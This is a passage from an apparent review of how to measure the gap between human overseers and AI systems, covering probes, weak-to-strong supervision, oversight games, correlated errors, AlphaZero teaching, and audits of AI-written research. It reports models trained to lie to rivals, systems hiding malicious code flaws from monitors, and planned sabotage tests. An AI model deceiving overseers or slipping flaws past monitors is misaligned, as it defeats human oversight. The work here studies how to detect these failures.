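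The researchers also asked the censored models to classify their own answers as true or false. The models did this nearly as well as an uncensored one. Anyone who asked in the right way could therefore have learned much of what the models suppressed, so that knowledge doesn't count as hidden under the definition in *Inside-Out*, even though the models would often have answered a direct question falsely.

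### What a probe may be measuring

A probe is itself trained, so it may have learned the task instead of finding knowledge in the model. The probe in *Inside-Out* is unlikely to have learned the answers themselves, because its 2,000 training questions shared no facts with the test questions, and training on other questions can't teach a linear classifier who wrote a particular book.

The probe could have learned more general cues. If researchers made up the wrong answers in the training data, the model would assign many of them a low probability, and the probe might learn to detect probability. If they used right answers to questions the model knows and wrong answers to questions it doesn't, the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows the subject. Gekhman and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing questions the model had answered correctly and pairing each right answer with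 a wrong answer the model had also produced.

A stronger form of the objection is that the comparison was uneven, because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions and the external scorers on none. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same questions to combine the model's output probabilities. If that classifier did as well as the probe, the 40% gap would reflect the benefit of training, not where the model stores its knowledge.

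A probe may also track something other than truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with models trained to give a known false answer. The prompt contains a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. Training rewards the model for telling an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite:

| Who asks | True bit | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
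| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to detect either one. These two possible probes would give opposite results in conversations with rivals.

Jayabahu scored the probes by how often they rated a case where the bit was 1 above a case where it was 0. Guessing gives 0.5. One model, a version of Gemma-2-9B, lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on its conversations with allies scored 0.006 at the final layer when tested on its conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same internal states, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

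The probe trained on both kinds also had about twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating truth from the rewarded answer. Because the bit was in the prompt, the probe may just have detected a copy of it. When a model had to infer the bit, none of the training methods produced reliable deception, so Jayabahu couldn't test this harder case properly.

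A probe that does well on honest answers may still fail to detect lies. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies. When the same conversations were with rivals instead, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

A probe trained only on cases the overseers understand may learn to detect expert opinion or the approved answer instead of the truth, because the three usually coincide in those cases. To tell them apart, overseers need examples where the model says something false and they know the truth. Such examples are scarcest where the model knows more than they do.

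One way around this is to train a probe on easy subjects and hope it also works on hard ones. Casademunt and colleagues found some support for this approach. Probes trained on unrelated statements detected the censored models' falsehoods about as well as the models themselves did. But people could check these falsehoods, so the harder cases remain untested.

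## Measuring the gap between people and systems

Researchers can also compare an overseer and a system by their behavior alone. The simplest measure is the difference in their test scores, but this doesn't show how well one could supervise, check or learn from the other. Several newer measures test that directly.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for a human overseer. They trained a larger model on the small model's answers, including its mistakes, and tested how well the larger model then performed. Their measure is

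performance gap recovered = (student taught by the supervisor − supervisor) / (student taught with correct answers − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 90% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 81% after learning from the supervisor, it has recovered (81 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 70%, of the gap. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, would recover nothing. With their best method, Burns and colleagues recovered nearly 80% of the gap on a set of language tasks when the two models differed greatly in size, but far less when they trained models to predict which answers people prefer.

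Both models read the same questions, so the measure reflects a difference in ability, not in available evidence. The denominator, 30 points in the example, is the student's potential lead over its supervisor. The ratio is the share of that lead the student achieves despite poor supervision, and it could also be 70% if the lead were only 3 points. Researchers need correct answers to calculate either figure, and people may not have them when they are the weak supervisor.

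### Ratings for overseers and systems

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues apply the idea to games in which an overseer tries to catch a system and the system tries to get past. In one game, for example, the system hides a malicious flaw in computer code and the overseer looks for it. If their ratings at the game are R_O and R_S, then

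chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_S − R_O)/400))

| System's lead in rating | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |

Each model also has a general rating, based on how people compare its answers with those of other models. Engels and colleagues describe skill at an oversight game as staying flat while a model's general rating is too low for it to play properly, then rising in a straight line with the rating, and flattening again once the model has mastered the game. The slope can differ between overseers and the systems they oversee. If it is steeper for overseers, a system's 400-point lead in general rating becomes a smaller lead in the game.

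They also consider chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. At the success rates in the table, two steps of 200 points would both succeed only about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), which is worse than one step of 400. For a system 400 general points above the first overseer, the calculated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, and about 10% or less in the code game and a war game.

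A rating measures skill at a contest but doesn't separate the sources of that skill, which may include better inference, a talent for concealment, or the system's access to its own workings, since it knows where it put the flaw. The debate result may also have a simpler explanation. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that the difficulty of the debated questions stayed the same. Stronger judges may therefore have won because they already knew more of the answers, rather than because they evaluated the arguments better.

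### Assistants that make the same mistakes

An overseer who is far behind may use another AI model to check the system. How much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measure the similarity of two models as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

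The expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Without correcting for it, any two accurate models would look alike because both are usually right. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to every option, and it counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that they match.

Suppose that a system and an assistant each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 65 questions. If they actually agree on 90, including 15 with the same wrong answer, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. An overseer who investigates every disagreement would then see the following:

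| Assistant | Disagreements | System's mistakes among them | System's mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Similarity of 0 | About 35 | About 19 | About 1 |

The independent assistant creates more work, because about 16 of its disagreements are false alarms. But it exposes nearly all of the system's mistakes, while the similar one exposes a quarter of them, even though both have the same test score. An assistant's usefulness here, like v(A|H), the marginal value of an AI's information, depends on the information it has that the other party lacks.

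Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for ability. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Weak supervision worked better when supervisor and student were less similar, which suggests that some of the gap recovered in such experiments comes from combining different knowledge. An overseer who adds a newer and more accurate assistant may therefore gain less than the assistant's score suggests.

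### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Scores and ratings can show that people are behind a system without showing what knowledge they lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find knowledge that AlphaZero had and people didn't, and then teach it to people. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, while a search explores how the game might continue. It plays far better than any person but doesn't use language, so nobody can ask it to explain a move.

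Both players in a chess game see the whole board, so AlphaZero has no extra evidence about a position. Some of its lead comes from the sheer amount it can calculate. Schut and colleagues were looking for the rest, which they attribute to new knowledge or new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and test for one by checking whether it can be passed to another player and help that player solve a task. Within the network, they assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. They searched for these directions in three steps:

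1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves.
2. For each position, compare the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with others that it considered worse.
3. Find the simplest direction v that separates the chosen continuation from the rejected ones.

The third step solves the problem

minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

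where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected continuations. Minimising the sum favours directions that involve few of the network's numbers. The inequality is reversed when the purpose of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The directions correctly separated 99% of new examples by whether particular pieces were present and 92% by strategic theme, but only 76% for a set of concepts from the chess program Stockfish. Strengthening the direction for a theme inside the network could also help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for this kind of evidence when they require that a network use a representation.

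The researchers checked whether each direction found in AlphaZero's own play represented a concept that could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained the student on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the paper, students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gains didn't come only from extra practice.

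The next test was for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and ran all of them through the network. At one late layer, AlphaZero's positions produced activations that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions. The positions themselves varied about equally, in 728 and 730 directions. The researchers then measured how well the main directions from each set could reconstruct a concept:

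novelty = error using k directions from human games − error using k directions from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The score is indirect evidence of what people don't know, because the "human" directions describe how AlphaZero's network represents positions from human games, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that seldom occurs in those games.

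The final test therefore used people. Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below, first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

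| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

With 12 or 16 puzzles in each stage, these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn attack, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, and in one continuation White could then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the moves. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. Another concept, about using space while behind in material, was harder to teach. One grandmaster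 found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle.

This is the clearest case so far of measuring knowledge that doesn't take the form of statements. The procedure uses no list of truths or set of credences, and the grandmasters learned from the system through examples alone. It also shows that a gap in skill can be partly closed, though three of the four grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after studying.

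The evidence for learning may look stronger in the table than it is. There were only four players, and the later puzzles may have been easier. All four studied concept puzzles, so there was no control group of grandmasters who spent the same time on other AlphaZero games. The experiment with AI students had this kind of control. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

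### When evaluators expect the system to be right

Studying a system's answers helps people only if the answers are good. The grandmasters had reason to take AlphaZero's moves seriously because it was a strong player, but an overseer has to notice when a usually reliable system is wrong. Recchia and colleagues tested this ability in people who knew that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

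An overseer can always accept the system's answer without checking it, so the central comparison is

gain from oversight = accuracy of the person with the system − accuracy of the system

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They answered each question, discussed it with a GPT-3.5 model, and answered again. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and these were right for three of each person's four questions (75%). People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the discussion, so their gain over the model was 71 − 75, or −4 percentage points.

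Overall accuracy also doesn't show how people do in the cases that matter most for oversight, those in which the model is wrong. Each of the 192 people had one question on which the model's recorded answer was wrong. On that question, 72 of them (37.5%) ended with the right answer, while random guessing would give 50%. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the discussion. In another 40, people caught the model in contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

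Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They moved less towards its recorded answer and were more often right when that answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this last comparison. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

The second study allowed more time and outside sources. In it, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw an answer and an argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question. Those who also received the model's suggestions for what to look up were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Ten people who searched without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study.

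After their research, people became more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study that paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An argument for a wrong answer usually contains many true claims, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

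The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that belief, because everyone heard the same thing about the model's reliability. Isolating it would require telling some people that the model was usually right and others that it was usually wrong, then showing both groups the same answers. The web may also have contained misleading evidence. The study does show that access to the relevant evidence didn't make these people good at detecting the system's mistakes, so a definition that counts evidence alone would understate the gap between them and the system.

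An earlier study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) was more encouraging, because people who talked with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none. Part of the success could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy works while people know things that the model doesn't, so its benefit should shrink as models learn more of those facts.

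### When AI does most of the research

These experiments gave people one question at a time. At companies that develop AI, the amount of work to check may be a bigger problem than its difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If there is too much code to read, reviewers could understand any piece they check and still not understand most of it.

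Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define a gap for this situation:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. A company may achieve less oversight than it is capable of, for example if it has skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools but skips reviews to save money. Automation can widen or narrow the gap. AI agents produce more work to review and may leave people with less hands-on knowledge of the code, but they also keep detailed logs, help build tools for checking, and free researchers' time.

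The formula is written as a subtraction of two quantities, neither of which has a natural unit. How much oversight is needed depends on how one weighs safety against cost and speed, so Chan and colleagues track changes in the need for oversight rather than its absolute level. Of the 14 indicators they propose, the one that tracks the gap most directly is a record of defects in AI-generated work, including how serious they were, when people found them, and what kind of review the work had received. If the amount of review stays the same and defects become more common, the need for oversight has probably grown.

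A record of this kind can mislead, because it contains only the defects that somebody found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents produce 1,000 pieces of code, 5% of them defective, and reviewers find 80% of the defects. Output then rises to 4,000 pieces, and the overstretched reviewers find only 30%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 40 | 60 |
| Recorded defect rate | 4% | 1.5% |
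| Defects missed | 10 | 140 |

The recorded rate improves while the number of missed defects rises fourteenfold. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detection depends on later testing and review, which may work less well for AI mistakes than for human ones. They also propose instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and measuring how many attempts the company's oversight catches. Because the researchers would know about every attempt, they could also count the ones that oversight missed.

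Nobody has yet measured the oversight gap as a whole. Companies already collect some of the necessary data, for example through staff surveys and tests for misbehaviour, but they still have to build the system for recording and tracing defects. Bodkin and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on how often people intervene in agents' work, but none on whether staff understand that work. They also object that such indicators give no clear point at which a company should stop.

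Their own proposal tests people's understanding directly. Auditors from outside the company choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it. They then give the people responsible short notice and question them for about ninety minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one of them must show a thorough understanding. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can show they understand it.

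Auditing a sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. If a fraction f of the work would fail, and the auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed:

| Share of work that would fail | For a 50% chance of a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
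| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they noticed only half of the cases, a true rate of 10% would look like 5%, and they would need 45 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of detecting at least one case.

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They concede that if a pilot found no gaps in understanding, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps.

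Comment rates in open-source AI projects offer indirect evidence that human attention is falling. In mid-2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on code with signs of AI use as they had on all code in early 2024. For other code, the figure was 46%. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor came to submit 2.83 times as much code. The same number of comments spread over that much more code would have lowered the rate to about 35%. The decline therefore fits a fixed amount of human attention spread over more code at least as well as it fits reviewers losing interest, though each line receives less scrutiny in either case.

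An audit measures what people know about a piece of work, but not what the AI system knows about it. A team could pass even if the system that wrote the code had hidden a flaw that neither the team nor the auditors could recognise. Passing therefore rules out only one kind of gap, in which people approve work they could have understood but didn't.

### Where the correct answers come from

All these measures depend on someone knowing the truth. Burns and colleagues had correct labels for their tasks, and experts had checked the answers to Recchia and colleagues' questions. In the oversight games, the researchers knew which code contained a flaw. Auditors have to understand a piece of research well enough to judge the answers of the people who did it.

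AlphaZero's moves served as the answer key for the grandmasters, and people trust those moves because every game of chess ends in a result that anyone can check. But much of the work people want from advanced AI, such as a long-term safety plan, may not produce a clear result until it is too late to be useful.

Overseers can sometimes manage with an incomplete key. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart disease on the list. For each question, the researchers pick one of the K options at random and ask a specialist in that option whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, they record whether the system had avoided that option. When q is the fraction of these cases in which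 it had, an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy is

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose each question has four options and the system avoids the rejected one 90% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, because a system that is wrong on 30% of questions will have chosen the rejected option in a third of those cases, which is 10% of the total. At this accuracy, it takes about 386 rejections to give as precise an estimate as 100 complete answers.

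The method makes better use of what people know but doesn't measure a system against truths that nobody knows. If every specialist can reliably judge one option, the specialists already have the answer as distributed knowledge, and asking all of them would reveal it. The method is least reliable when the system knows more than the specialists do. If the system chooses the correct option and a specialist rejects it, the answer counts as a mistake. With four options, each such error lowers the estimate from Yin and colleagues' formula three times as much as an error in an ordinary answer key of the same length.
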